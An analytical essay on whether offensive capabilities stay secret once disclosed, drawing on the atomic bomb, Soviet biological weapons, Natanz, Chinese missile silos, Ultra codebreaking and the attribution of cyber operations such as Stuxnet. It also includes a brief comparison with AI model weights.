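# Can an offensive capability stay secret once the public knows it exists?

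## What can be secret about a capability, and what does disclosure give away?

An offensive capability is the ability to harm an opponent or to get into something the opponent wants to protect. Bombs, methods of finding submarines, and programs that break into computers all provide one. Governments now hide such capabilities almost automatically, but this habit is fairly recent. *Military Demonstration and Disclosure of New Weapons*, written by the American strategist Bernard Brodie in the early 1950s, found that nineteenth-century governments made little effort to keep new weapons secret. The London weekly *Engineering* printed cross-sections of the latest naval guns, and the German arms maker Krupp invited artillery experts from rival nations to watch its trials. By 1906, when Britain built the battleship *Dreadnought* under security restrictions, the practice was changing, and by 1914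 secrecy was the rule everywhere. Governments keep weapons secret because a weapon is more useful to its holder while nobody else has it or has prepared for it.

Four kinds of secret about a capability matter here. The first is its existence, meaning that such a thing is possible and that somebody has it. The second is the holder. The third is the method, which covers how the holder made it and how it works. The fourth is the working copy, the usable device or code itself. Nobody can know the holder without knowing that the capability exists, but otherwise a person can often have one of the four without another. A soldier can fire a captured rifle that no factory in his country could make, and an engineer can know how to build a missile without having one.

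### The atomic bomb in August 1945

Within a day of bombing Hiroshima, the United States disclosed that it had built an atomic bomb but kept most of the method secret. President Harry Truman's statement of 6 August 1945, released sixteen hours after the bombing and reprinted in TCC's college library guide *Oppenheimer and the Atomic Bomb*, gave the bomb's power (more than 20,000 tons of TNT) and the project's cost (two billion dollars). Truman said the government did not intend "to divulge the technical processes of production or all the military applications". On the same day, Stimson (1945), in *Statement on the Atomic Bomb by Secretary of War Stimson*, named the production sites in Tennessee and Washington State, the laboratory near Santa Fe and many of the firms involved, but refused to describe the exact methods of production or how the bomb worked.

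No one else got a working copy either. According to Brodie, the two bombs dropped on Japan were the only ones the United States had, with a third well advanced, and a bomb that explodes leaves nothing for a rival to take apart. Other weapons are harder to use without giving a rival a specimen. Brodie's example is the US Navy's proximity fuze, which set off a shell as it passed close to an aircraft. For almost two years, commanders allowed only ships at sea to fire it at aircraft, because no one would recover the shells from the sea. Artillery on land got it in December 1944, when the war in Europe was nearly over.

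Existence and method were harder to separate than the two statements suggest, because knowing that a weapon worked is itself technical information. Arvin Quist's *Security Classification of Information* counts Hiroshima as the first "declassification" of atomic secrets and Nagasaki as the second, since the second bomb revealed that plutonium could serve as the explosive material. The third was the project's official history, *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes* (1945), which the government published within a week of Hiroshima. In it, the physicist Henry DeWolf Smyth warned readers that secrecy had made him leave out "many interesting developments".

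Smyth and his colleague Richard Tolman had drawn up rules for what the history could include, which Quist reproduces. One test was whether competent scientists could deduce or guess a fact from what they already knew, "combined with the knowledge that the project was in the overall successful". Another was whether a group of fifteen, with at most five senior people, could discover the fact in a well-equipped college laboratory within a year. The rules excluded anything about the construction of a bomb. The first test implies that the announcement had already given away part of the method. A physicist who knows that a bomb works no longer has to wonder whether to try. Some of the project's scientists went further in a statement that Time's *International Heads Up* quoted in 1945, saying that the greatest secret had been that anyone could develop the bomb successfully.

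Brodie agreed that the bomb's existence was the most important single secret about it, but he saw a "great hiatus" between knowing that a complicated weapon exists and knowing how to produce and operate it. He listed four purposes of secrecy about such a weapon: to avoid prompting a rival to build one, to avoid making the rival's work easier, to hide the strategic ideas behind the weapon, and to preserve surprise. Disclosing that the weapon exists damages all of these except the second. Brodie thought that after Hiroshima, secrecy about how the bomb was made could do little more than delay the first Soviet bomb and keep it less efficient than the American ones. He still valued the delay, and thought that scientists who said there was "no secret" because the Soviets would build a bomb sooner or later had forgotten that the timing mattered politically.

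### Copying and countering

A rival who learns of a weapon can reduce its value by copying it, which ends the owner's monopoly, or by countering it, which makes it less effective for whoever has it. When the Soviet Union tested its own atomic bomb in 1949, the United States lost its monopoly, but its bombs remained just as destructive. No one could offer a defence against them. A writer in the University of Chicago Magazine observed that armour had countered the lance and jamming had countered radar, but that there was "no counter-measure in sight" for the atomic bomb.

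Submarine tracking shows the other kind of loss. *Invisible Doomsday Machines* (Green and Long, 2017) recounts that the United States was very successful at following Soviet ballistic missile submarines in the 1960s. American leaders kept quiet about it for fear that the Soviets would respond, for instance by making their boats quieter. A spy ring revealed the capability, the Soviets did respond, and the United States needed years to win back some of what it had lost. The Soviet Navy did not have to copy the American system, and presumably its engineers did not have to understand it fully either, since knowing that the enemy can hear your submarines is already a reason to make them quieter.

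Copying a capability requires the method or a working copy. Countering it can require much less, in some cases little more than knowing that it exists and roughly what it exploits. A few weapons can be both copied and countered. Brodie notes that chlorine gas was extremely effective when first used in the First World War, but that armies quickly found both protection against it and the means to retaliate.

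Disclosure does not automatically cause either loss. By 1851 the Prussians had adopted the needle-gun, a rifle that a soldier could load while lying down. They fired it beside their Austrian allies in Denmark in 1864. The Austrians had every chance to adopt it but did not, and the Prussians defeated them with it in 1866. American stealth aircraft were built to be hard to see on radar. Green and Long report that in the 1980s the United States let the Soviets learn that stealth worked while apparently feeding them false information about how it worked. In 1988 the CIA judged that the Soviets knew enough to anticipate the threat, but it had no evidence of a Soviet system to defeat stealth. Disclosure gives a rival an opportunity, but whether the rival takes it depends on cost, skill and time, and sometimes on bureaucratic dullness.

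### Clandestine, covert and classified

The submarine-tracking case is what Green and Long call a clandestine capability, a military or intelligence capability that loses much of its value if the adversary learns enough to counter it. They contrast it with an ordinary tank or missile, which still works when the enemy knows about it. By this standard the atomic bomb was never a clandestine capability, even though it was developed in secret. The distinction is a matter of degree. *Conceal or Reveal* (Green and Long 2020) later used it to explain when states reveal their capabilities.

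The Congressional Research Service's *Covert Action and Clandestine Activities of the Intelligence Community* (2018) sets out the American usage, in which a clandestine activity is one the government tries to hide, while a covert operation is one whose sponsor it tries to hide. The effects of a covert operation, such as a wrecked factory, may be in full view as long as nobody can establish who caused them. In the terms used above, covertness hides the holder, while clandestinity hides existence, or at least enough of the method to prevent a countermeasure. An operation can be both covert and clandestine. United States law requires a formal finding by the president for a covert action but not for a clandestine activity.

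Classified information is information whose circulation a government has restricted by rule, and the restriction can remain after the information is no longer secret. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 classed all data on the manufacture or use of atomic weapons as "Restricted Data" unless the new Atomic Energy Commission determined that publishing them would not harm the common defence. Quist records that in 1947 the Commission's declassification branch told its staff that, on certain topics, they could not treat publication in a foreign country as grounds for release. Brodie met the same attitude during the war, when American officers were under orders not to mention radar long after their superiors knew that the enemy was using its own. A document's classification is therefore poor evidence that a rival lacks the information in it.

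### Who finds out, and when

The German government already knew the fact that the radar orders kept from the American public. At least three audiences can learn a secret, often at different times: the adversary's government, other governments, and the public.

The British and Canadian governments knew about the bomb from early on. Stimson explained that both had held seats since 1943 on the committee that directed the joint work. Brodie writes that the Soviet government found out through its own channels, then heard of the bomb from American representatives at the Potsdam conference in the summer of 1945. The public, including most of the people who worked in the plants, learned of it on 6 August. Even members of Congress had voted the money on the War Department's assurance that it was essential. The Soviet government therefore learned rather little from the announcement, although Brodie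 supposed that the use of the bomb must have impressed even people who knew about it.

The method stayed secret from the public and most governments. It was less well kept from the Soviet government, the rival that mattered most, because informers and spies had passed it some of the technical information. Brodie doubted that anyone would ever know how much this had hastened the Soviet bomb.

An adversary's government can also learn of a capability first and choose to tell everyone else, as the United States did when Truman announced the first Soviet nuclear test. Allies may be the last to learn. France refused throughout the First World War to share the recoil mechanism of its 75-millimetre field gun with its allies.

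The audience that matters depends on the kind of loss. For submarine tracking to be countered, only the submarines' owner needs to find out about it. Whether a bomb spreads to third countries depends on what their governments can learn, and a public announcement reaches all of them at once.

### Software flaws and AI models

A zero-day vulnerability is a software flaw that the software's maker does not know about, so no fix exists. An attacker who knows about the flaw can write a program, called an exploit, that uses it to get in. The exploit is a nearly pure example of a clandestine capability, because once the maker learns of the flaw, its programmers can write a fix, and the exploit fails on every machine whose owner installs it. Green and Long describe a close military parallel in the alleged American efforts to disable North Korean missiles before launch by cyber and electronic means,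 which North Korea could largely or entirely nullify by repairing the weaknesses in its systems.

How much a disclosure about software flaws gives away depends on how specific it is. A government that admits to holding some zero-day vulnerabilities tells its rivals almost nothing, but if it admits to having a way into one version of one browser, it tells the browser's maker where to search. James Holmes (2020) writes in *Article Review 145* that a navy can reveal that its missiles can hit ships from several hundred miles away while keeping the technical data secret. This works because knowing a missile's range does little to help an enemy stop it. A government can safely reveal much less about a software flaw that a programmer could repair in an afternoon.

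A current AI model consists mainly of its weights, a very large set of numbers that determine how the model turns an input into an output. The developer sets the weights by training the model on data. Anyone who obtains the files containing the weights and has powerful enough computers can run the model without knowing how the developer trained it. The weights and the software to run them are therefore the working copy, and the method consists of the training data and code and a good deal of practical skill.

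Anyone can download, run and modify the weights of an open-weight model. Its developer has given away a working copy but may have kept much of the method secret, which is roughly the reverse of what the United States did in 1945. Unlike bombs, weights cost almost nothing to copy, and the developer cannot recall them after release. A withheld model is publicly known, but only selected users may use it. One example is Claude Mythos Preview, which the AI company Anthropic announced in April 2026. Users of a withheld model typically send requests to computers that the developer or its partners control, so they can use the capability without having a copy.

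| | Atomic bomb, 1945 | Zero-day vulnerability | AI model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existence | A fission bomb works | Somebody can break into a given product | A model can do a given dangerous task |
| Holder | The United States | An agency, a company or a criminal group | The developer |
| Method | Production of the explosive material; design of the bomb | The flaw and the way to exploit it | Training data, code and practical skill |
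| Working copy | A finished bomb | The exploit program | The weights, with software to run them |
| Main way to lose the advantage | Copying | Countering | Copying; also countering, if the targets can protect themselves |

The last cell of the table is awkward. Suppose a model is good at finding flaws in software. Another developer may train a model that does the same, and the original developer would then no longer be the only one with the capability. The makers of the software may also repair the flaws before anyone uses them, which would make the capability less dangerous in anyone's hands.

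Disclosing that a capability exists therefore leaves open which of the other secrets (the holder, the method, and the working copy) can still be kept, for how long, and from whom.

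## How are concealed weapons and programmes discovered?

A large weapons programme employs many people, occupies buildings and buys unusual equipment, and its owner has to hide all of this for years. Outsiders have discovered such programmes by talking to employees, investigating accidents, following purchases and studying satellite photographs. Satellite photographs show construction but rarely what goes on indoors. An employee can explain what a building is for, but he may be lying or may know only his own part of the programme.

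### A technician at Dimona

Israel began building a nuclear reactor near Dimona, in the Negev desert, in 1958, and started it up sometime between 1962 and 1964. Newspapers were reporting on the reactor by December 1960, when Prime Minister David Ben-Gurion told parliament that it was for peaceful research. By the end of the 1960s, American intelligence believed that Israel had nuclear weapons. The public had no inside account of the work until 1986.

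That account came from Mordechai Vanunu, a former technician at the site who said he opposed weapons of mass destruction. He gave the London *Sunday Times* a description of the plant and photographs he had taken inside it, and the newspaper asked nuclear scientists to check them before publishing. An agent of Mossad, the Israeli intelligence service, persuaded him to travel from Britain to Rome, where Mossad drugged and abducted him. An Israeli court tried him in secret and sentenced him to 18 years in prison. His abduction and imprisonment made his story more believable, since a government has little reason to treat someone this way over a false story.

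No satellite could have taken Vanunu's photographs, which left little doubt about what the site was for. But as a technician, he was unlikely to know how many bombs his government had, so outsiders had to estimate the number from the plutonium production he described.

### An anthrax outbreak in Sverdlovsk

The Soviet biological weapons programme was much larger than Dimona. It was also easier to disguise, because a laboratory that grows bacteria for weapons looks much like one that makes vaccines. The Soviet Union had signed the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, which forbids the development and production of such weapons. According to Hoffman's *Cracking open the Soviet biological weapons system, 1990* (2010), it nevertheless built a huge research organisation called Biopreparat from the mid-1970s and claimed that its work was civilian.

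In April and May 1979, at least 66 people died of anthrax in Sverdlovsk, a city of 1.2 million people east of Moscow. Soviet officials said the victims had caught it from infected animals and contaminated meat. The first report to reach the West, in a Frankfurt émigré newspaper that October, gave no details and put the deaths in the thousands. *U.S. Intelligence on the Deadliest Modern Outbreak* (Wampler and Blanton, 2001) collects the American documents on what followed. The CIA at first thought the evidence insufficient to blame a weapons accident. Early in 1980, the newspaper printed a fuller story, which gave analysts their first reason to look for evidence in satellite images and intercepted communications that the United States had held since the previous spring. They found signs of roadblocks and decontamination trucks around Compound 19, a military site in the city, and of a visit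 by the Soviet defence minister.

The American government blamed an anthrax outbreak in Sverdlovsk on an accident at a Soviet weapons facility, and the two governments argued about it for twelve years. The Soviet Union blamed infected livestock, and there was some evidence for this. Anthrax was endemic among the region's livestock, and veterinarians had reported sick animals before doctors reported sick people. Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist whom the CIA asked to examine the evidence, doubted the American account. Most of the intelligence was second-hand, and an American professor who had been living in Sverdlovsk had noticed nothing unusual. The same agencies had also accused Soviet allies of spraying a poison called "yellow rain" in Southeast Asia, but investigators, including Meselson, eventually found that charge unsubstantiated. In 1988 Meselson arranged for Soviet physicians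 to present their case in the United States, and the next year he told a Senate hearing that the evidence supported their account.

The political obstacle disappeared when the Soviet Union collapsed. Boris Yeltsin, the first president of independent Russia, had been the Communist Party chief in Sverdlovsk in 1979. He told President George Bush in February 1992 that the American accusation was correct, and he said so publicly in May. The Los Angeles Times (1992) reported that American intelligence analysts took this as their final vindication. But Yeltsin gave no details, and the head of his own disarmament committee then expressed doubt. In June 1992, after years of asking, Meselson was able to take scientists to the city.

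Because the KGB, the Soviet security service, had confiscated the hospital records, Meselson, Guillemin and colleagues (1994), in *The Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979*, reconstructed the outbreak from gravestones, pathologists' notes on 42 autopsies, and a list of 68 dead that the Russian government had used to compensate families. They also interviewed relatives and friends of 43 people on the list to find out where each had lived and worked. They then mapped where 66 patients had probably been in the daytime during the first week of April 1979. Sixty of these locations were in a narrow zone about four kilometres long, from Compound 19 to the southern edge of the city.

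Investigators dated the release from a few victims who normally lived and worked outside the zone. Five had attended classes for military reservists that began on Monday 2 April at an army base inside it. The first recorded patient fell ill on 4 April. Weather records from the city's airport showed that between those dates the wind had blown along the line of the zone only on 2 April, and seldom did so during the rest of the month. Sheep and cattle had died of anthrax in six villages along the same line, up to 50 kilometres away. Meselson and colleagues concluded that a cloud of anthrax spores had escaped from Compound 19 during the day on 2 April.

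American intelligence had therefore been right about the source, but partly wrong about how people had caught the disease. Because deaths continued for nearly two months, its analysts had assumed that the later victims had eaten infected meat. The 1994 study found that exposure on a single day could explain all the deaths, with the slowest fatal case taking 43 days to develop. Experiments on monkeys had already shown that spores could survive in the lungs for weeks.

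The map could not show what the spores were for. The convention allows defensive research, and officers at Compound 19 said they had been working on a vaccine. Meselson and colleagues estimated that the cloud had contained between a few milligrams and nearly a gram of spores, an amount that a small defensive laboratory might have had. American specialists thought the release must have involved pounds of spores, and one recalled that he and his colleagues "hooted" at the estimate. People who had worked in the Soviet programme later explained that maintenance staff had failed to replace a filter in a vent of an anthrax production plant.

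The Russian military still did not concede. In 1998 a general told an interviewer that nobody on the base had fallen ill, although the government's compensation list included five residents of Compound 19.

### Defectors from Biopreparat

Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed one of Biopreparat's main research institutes, could explain the purpose. He defected to Britain in October 1989, roughly fifteen years after the organisation began. The Irish Times' obituary of him, *Revealed secret Soviet plans for biological weapons*, recounted his description of a network of laboratories where several thousand people worked on diseases such as plague and smallpox. Hoffman adds that the work included genetically engineered germs.

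Many in the West had not expected anything on this scale. An expert interviewed by PBS blamed a myth that arose after President Richard Nixon ended the American biological weapons programme in 1969. People assumed that the Americans had given up the weapons because they did not work, and that the Soviets would therefore not bother with them.

Britain and the United States kept Pasechnik's information from the public. Their ambassadors delivered a formal protest in Moscow in May 1990, and Bush raised the matter privately with the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, the following month. The Spectator (1993) claimed to be the first British publication to print Pasechnik's name, more than three years after he arrived. Zilinskas dates the first naming to 1994, in another British publication. Either way, the Soviet government knew about the discovery long before most people in any of the three countries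 did.

Soviet officials continued to deny the programme after the defection. According to internal papers that Hoffman obtained, the foreign ministry proposed in January 1990 to tell the West that the Sverdlovsk outbreak was under investigation and to exchange some information. The defence minister objected that this would contradict every previous Soviet statement, and the foreign ministry withdrew the wording. In August the foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, had talking points for his American counterpart denying that the Soviet Union had any biological weapons. British and American experts toured several sites in January 1991 and left more suspicious than when they arrived.

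Ken Alibek, a second senior defector, had been Biopreparat's deputy director and reached the United States in 1992. In *Biohazard*, he says that he gave American officials their "first comprehensive picture" of its activities, but that is his own estimate, and Pasechnik had already been talking for three years. According to a National Defense University paper, even managers at Biopreparat, the civilian part of the programme, lacked the clearance to know about high-level decisions, such as the order to work out how the armed forces would use the weapons. Both men could therefore describe their own work honestly and in detail while still guessing about the general staff's decisions.

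Physical evidence can make up for some of the weaknesses of other evidence. In 1995, an American team visited a former Soviet plant at Stepnogorsk, in newly independent Kazakhstan, and could examine the equipment. Wampler and Blanton give the plant's estimated capacity as 300 tons of anthrax spores in 220 days.

### An enrichment plant at Natanz

Iran began building two uranium enrichment plants near Natanz in 2001, according to Iran Watch. They were to use gas centrifuges, fast-spinning machines that raise the share of the kind of uranium that sustains a chain reaction. The same type of machine can produce both the slightly enriched uranium that power stations need and the highly enriched uranium that bombs need. Iran's treaty obligations did not forbid enrichment, but Iran had not told the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites, about the plants.

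The public heard of Natanz on 14 August 2002, when an exiled opposition group, the National Council of Resistance of Iran, held a press conference in Washington. The group wrote in *Information on Two Top Secret Nuclear Sites of the Iranian Regime* (2002) that the site had been secret until that day.

The American government knew about Iran's enrichment plant at Natanz before the opposition group NCRI revealed the site in 2002. *NCRI Did Not Discover Natanz* (Arms Control Wonk, 2006), by the arms-control researcher Jeffrey Lewis, sets out the sequence, relying largely on a December 2002 report by the journalist Mark Hibbs. American analysts had suspected an enrichment plant for about a year, based partly on satellite images and Iran's purchases. In mid-2002 the United States gave the IAEA the exact coordinates. A few weeks later, the NCRI publicly identified the correct location but mistakenly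 described the site as a plant for making reactor fuel.

Whoever announces a discovery may not have made it. Lewis thinks that somebody leaked the American findings to the opposition group, while the Christian Science Monitor's *Revelations from inside Iran* reports a widespread belief that the evidence came from Israeli intelligence. Neither account is proven, but a government might use a go-between to publicise the site without revealing how it had found it. Lewis believes this is why American officials let the group keep the credit, and he cites a claim that they had an informant inside the Pakistani-led network that sold centrifuge technology.

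In December 2002 the Institute for Science and International Security published commercial satellite images of Natanz that helped correct the group's mistake. In *Iran Building Nuclear Fuel Cycle Facilities*, its analysts judged from the buildings that the site was more likely to be a centrifuge plant than a fuel factory. Iran acknowledged the site in February 2003, and IAEA inspectors visited it the same month. In August the agency confirmed that samples from Natanz contained particles of highly enriched uranium (RFE/RL, 2003). Iran denied having enriched the uranium, and the particles' presence alone did not prove who had.

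Unlike satellite analysts, inspectors can take samples and ask questions. But they usually need somebody to tell them where to go, and the host government has to let them in.

### Missile silos near Yumen

By 2021 outsiders could find a missile site without a government giving them its coordinates. On 30 June that year *The Washington Post* reported that China was building more than 100 silos for intercontinental missiles in its western desert. The Anchorage Daily News also ran the story, as *China is building more than 100 new missile silos* (2021). Decker Eveleth, an intern at a research centre in California, had found the silos on commercial satellite images. Lewis, who worked at the same centre, had started searching because an American admiral had warned Congress about Chinese missile silos. The warning means that American intelligence had probably already seen at least some of the construction.

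In *Chinese ICBM Silos*, Lewis and Eveleth (2021) describe how they identified missile silos under construction near the city of Yumen. They counted 120 construction sites, roughly three kilometres apart, across about 700 square miles. Most were covered by large shelters, which they recognised from a Chinese missile training area where silo parts had been lying in the open beside the same kind of shelter. Earlier images of some Yumen sites showed a round pit before workers covered it. Trenches, presumably for cables, linked the silos in groups of ten to what looked like underground control centres.

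Shephard Media's *What's the reason behind China's ICBM silo building spree?* notes that the shelters, inflatable domes about 70 metres wide, hid the details of the construction. But the domes also gave the analysts a distinctive shape to look for.

The images that made this possible came from the company Planet, whose small satellites photographed the area almost every day at a resolution of about three metres. That is too coarse to show a person, but a 70-metre dome is easy to see. A typical high-resolution satellite image covers about 30 square miles, so photographing the whole field once would have taken more than twenty of them, and somebody would have had to know where to aim. The analysts first thought that work had begun after February 2021, then found earlier images in Planet's archive that moved the start to March 2020, about fifteen months before the public learned of the field.

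Two more fields became public within weeks. Matt Korda of the Federation of American Scientists found one near Hami, which the federation announced on 26 July. The Arms Control Association's *New Chinese Missile Silo Fields Discovered* records that a US Air Force research institute publicised what appeared to be a third on 12 August. CNAS's *Commercial satellites — not U.S. intelligence — revealed China’s missile program* (2021) described the finds as a sign that governments had lost their near-monopoly on this kind of intelligence.

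Nobody could tell from the pictures how many missiles China meant to put in the silos. In the late 1970s the United States had planned to move 200 missiles among 4,600 shelters, so that the Soviet Union would have to attack every shelter to be sure of destroying the missiles. China studied the idea in the 1980s and dug shallow fake silos instead. Lewis leaned strongly towards thinking Yumen was another such shell game, with fewer missiles than silos, while Eveleth was neutral. In a shell game, the opponent has to see all the silos without knowing which ones hold missiles.

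Satellite analysis works best on things that are large, outdoors and distinctive. The missile silos were all three. Biopreparat's laboratories, which passed for civilian ones, would have been much harder to identify from above.

### British codebreaking

Some very large secret programmes have stayed out of public view for decades. During the Second World War, codebreakers at Bletchley Park in Britain read many of the messages that the German armed forces enciphered with the Enigma machine, building on work that Polish mathematicians had shared in July 1939. The resulting intelligence was called Ultra. Tens of thousands of people worked on Ultra or on wartime deception, yet the story became widely known only in 1974, when a former officer, Frederick Winterbotham, published *The Ultra Secret*. John Campbell writes in *An Update on the Interpretation of the Ultra Documentation* that the book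 took historians completely by surprise.

Ultra, Britain's wartime codebreaking intelligence, stayed secret partly because the British government worked hard to hide it. *Policing the Past* (Aldrich, 2004) shows that officials began planning before the war was over. In July 1945 Britain's senior intelligence committee ruled that the existence of this intelligence should "NEVER be disclosed". The codebreakers wanted to use their methods against future enemies. They also feared that the Germans would say they had not been fairly beaten. The committee worried that historians who compared British and German records would notice how quickly the Allies had reacted to German moves and guess why. So the government told its official historians about Ultra and made them promise to leave it out. It screened the memoirs of generals and ministers, and persuaded Winston Churchill to paraphrase the telegrams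 in his history of the war, because the exact wording might have helped the Soviets break a British cipher.

The same government also wanted to protect the secrets of the Special Operations Executive, which had organised sabotage and resistance in occupied Europe, but memoirs about it began to appear in 1945. Effort alone therefore does not explain why the codebreaking stayed secret for longer. Aldrich attributes the difference to the nature of the work. Sabotage attracts attention, and it involved foreign resistance groups who wanted credit and owed the British no silence. Codebreakers mostly listen, which leaves no damage or loss for the enemy to notice.

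Luck also did a good deal to keep Allied codebreaking secret. Part of the secret was available for seven years in a book about Enigma published in Polish in 1967, which Aldrich notes was largely ignored. A French officer who had worked on Enigma published his own account in 1973, to little more effect. The historian Harold Deutsch was later astonished by how little anyone had speculated about Allied codebreaking.

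Britain may have cared less about keeping Ultra from the public than from other countries, which David Kahn suggested were the target of the secrecy when he reviewed Winterbotham's book in 1974. Moscow presumably knew something already, because Kim Philby, a Soviet agent inside British intelligence, had visited a secret British codebreaking office. But Britain had apparently collected thousands of Enigma machines after the war and sold some to newly independent states, whose messages it could presumably still read. If so, Ultra was still a clandestine capability long after Germany's defeat, and a public history would have led those states to buy different machines.

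By the late 1960s secrecy had become less useful to the government. Wartime records were due for release, and Philby's memoirs had made British intelligence look foolish, so officials wanted the public to hear about its successes. They were willing to consider publishing a "what" history, which would tell what intelligence had contributed to the war, but not a "how" history, which would explain its sources and methods.

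### Programmes that nobody has found

It is tempting to take an average of these cases and conclude that a secret programme lasts so many years.

| Case | Began | Known to other governments | Known to the public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons work at Dimona | 1958 (reactor construction) | Suspected during the 1960s | Inside account in 1986 |
| Biopreparat | Mid-1970s | Confirmed by a defector in 1989 | 1992 to 1994 |
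| Natanz | 2001 | Suspected from about the end of 2001 | August 2002 |
| Silos near Yumen | March 2020 | Probably before the public | June 2021 |
| British reading of Enigma | About 1940 | Shared with allies during the war | 1974 |

The average would be misleadingly short, because the table cannot include programmes that are still secret, however long they have lasted. The problem is worse for recent programmes. A list drawn up in 2021 could include a programme that began in 2020 only if outsiders found it within about a year, which makes recent programmes look harder to hide than they may be. Commercial satellites have made large construction sites harder to hide, but the Yumen case alone does not show how many smaller or better-disguised projects the satellites have missed.

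The known cases are also unrepresentative in kind. Programmes that need large construction sites in the desert, or that accidentally kill people downwind, are more likely to be discovered than programmes that need only a few rooms and some mathematicians. A historian listing known programmes in 1973 would probably have included the wartime saboteurs, whose memoirs had been appearing since 1945, but left out Ultra, the Allied codebreaking programme, which was not yet widely known. He might well have concluded that wartime secrets come out within a few years of the war's end.

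## How is a covert operation traced to its author and made public?

The silos near Yumen were in China, so it was obvious who owned them. A covert operation takes effect in another country, and its sponsor will have tried to leave no evidence there that identifies it. Investigators have to attribute the operation, which means establishing who carried out an operation or owns a capability, with a stated degree of confidence. After an air raid, the victim can often identify the air force from the type of plane and its flight path. Intruders in a computer network are harder to identify because they carry no markings and may route their attack through other people's machines.

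### From a compromised computer to a government

*Attributing Cyber Attacks* (Rid and Buchanan, 2014) treats attribution as a matter of degree and describes work on several levels. At the technical level, analysts ask how the intruders carried out the attack. At the operational level, they ask what kind of operation it was, and at the strategic level, who was responsible and why. Communicating the findings to others is a further task. Investigators move back and forth between the levels. For example, a tip from an informant may lead them to a computer that nobody had suspected.

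The technical work usually begins with a sign of trouble, such as a known malicious program. Analysts then find out how the intruders got in, what their software did and which machines controlled it. Intruders tend to reuse software and servers to save effort, so the same ones may turn up in several operations. Their habits can also help identify them. When American prosecutors charged five Chinese officers with hacking in 2014, part of the evidence was that the group switched off its control infrastructure at lunchtime, overnight and at weekends, matching office hours in Shanghai.

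At the operational level, analysts combine these traces with other information and test competing explanations. In a 2014 case, a researcher at the security company CrowdStrike started from "cpyy", a nickname one intruder used. Registration records connected it to a man called Chen Ping, whose online photo album had a folder named "office". Details in the pictures led the researcher to a building in Shanghai, the headquarters of a Chinese army unit. Rid and Buchanan found this convincing, but report that two other leading security companies were more sceptical of research into individual hackers.

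Investigators can rarely tell from code who ordered an operation, so this part of attribution depends most on other sources. In 1998, American officials discovered that foreign spies had been copying files from the Defense Department, NASA and several universities. Military investigators added intercepted communications and human informants to the forensic evidence. They also checked old overhead images of suspected buildings for recently installed communications equipment. A private company could not have done most of this work, which let the investigators attribute the intrusions, known as Moonlight Maze, to the Russian government with reasonable certainty.

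Attribution becomes less certain as it moves from technical questions to motive. An analyst may be sure how a program got into a network, fairly sure which group sent it, and only guessing at what that group's government wanted. Rid and Buchanan therefore want public attributions to include levels of confidence, as intelligence estimates do, and more of the evidence, so that outsiders can check it and protect their own networks. But publishing also alerts the intruders. After the security company Kaspersky described a spying operation called Careto in February 2014, the operators dismantled it within an hour.

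### Stuxnet

The best-documented case is Stuxnet, a worm (a program that copies itself from one machine to another). On 17 June 2010, Sergey Ulasen, who ran the antivirus division of VirusBlokAda, a small company in Minsk, read a report about a customer's computer in Iran that kept restarting. Zetter (2011) recounts that the computer appeared to have a virus, which turned out to be the worm.

Stuxnet could spread on USB sticks, so it could reach computers with no internet connection. *W32 Stuxnet Dossier* (Falliere, O Murchu and Chien, 2011) reports that it used four zero-day vulnerabilities and carried files signed with digital certificates from two real hardware companies. It was designed to reprogram a type of small industrial computer made by Siemens and to hide the changes from the plant's operators.

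The security company Symantec, where all three worked, monitored traffic to the worm's control servers. By the end of September it had counted about 100,000 infected machines, some 60 per cent of them in Iran. Each copy of the worm also carried a record of the machines it had passed through, which the attackers had presumably kept for their own use. From 3,280 samples, Falliere and colleagues traced 12,000 infections back to ten original ones at five organisations, all of which had a presence in Iran. The analysts could work out from this record where the operation had started, but not what the worm was meant to break. The dossier's summary still listed a gas pipeline and a power plant as examples of possible targets.

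On 16 September 2010, the control-systems expert Ralph Langner and his team published their conclusion that Stuxnet's target was Iran's nuclear programme. According to Langner's *Stuxnet analysis*, nobody wanted to believe this for months. A Dutch expert then answered Symantec's public call for help, and Symantec's analysts worked out that Stuxnet acted only on systems with frequency converters from a company in Finland or one in Tehran. These devices control the speed of motors.

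In December 2010, the Institute for Science and International Security's *Did Stuxnet Take Out 1000 Centrifuges at the Natanz Enrichment Plant?* narrowed the target further. It concluded that the frequencies in the code implied the IR-1, the centrifuge Iran used at Natanz. Stuxnet would raise the frequency from its normal 1,064 hertz towards 1,410 for fifteen minutes, wait about 27 days, and then lower it towards 2 hertz for fifty minutes. It also shut off the warnings meant to alert the operators. Iran had replaced about 1,000 centrifuges in late 2009 or early 2010, more than its usual rate of breakage would explain. The institute called Stuxnet a reasonable explanation but said questions remained.

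None of this identified the sponsor, which had to be inferred from what the operation required. To test the worm, its makers would have needed IR-1 centrifuges, which few governments and probably no private group could obtain. They also knew technical details of the plant that were hard to get. The United States and Israel had the means and an obvious motive. Other clues were weaker. Richard Clarke, a former White House security official, thought the worm's careful checks on its target had the feel of "a team of Washington lawyers". SC Magazine reported a controversy over a file named "Myrtus", which some people took as a reference to the biblical Queen Esther, whose Hebrew name means myrtle, and others as an engineer's abbreviation for control equipment. Neither reading was strong evidence, because a file name is easy to fake.

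On 1 June 2012 *The New York Times* attributed Stuxnet to the United States and Israel, citing participants in the programme. *Obama Order Sped Up Wave of Cyberattacks Against Iran* (D'Ascanio, 2015) reprints long extracts from the article. The newspaper reported that the operation, code-named Olympic Games, began under President George W. Bush, that President Barack Obama expanded it, and that American laboratories tested the worm on centrifuges that Libya had handed over. It also wrote that forensic study of the code had not established who was responsible, and that the American government had never admitted using a cyberweapon. Small Wars Journal's *Stuxnet was Work of U.S. and Israeli Experts* (2012) records that *The Washington Post*, citing officials, also named the two countries that month.

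| Conclusion about Stuxnet | Main evidence | Kind of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| It was aimed at Iran | Traffic to control servers; infection records in each copy | Code and network data |
| It was built to damage centrifuges | Required equipment and motor speeds | Code, read with knowledge of the IR-1 |
| A capable state built it | Cost, testing and inside knowledge of the plant | Inference |
| The United States and Israel built it | Accounts by participants and officials | Human sources |

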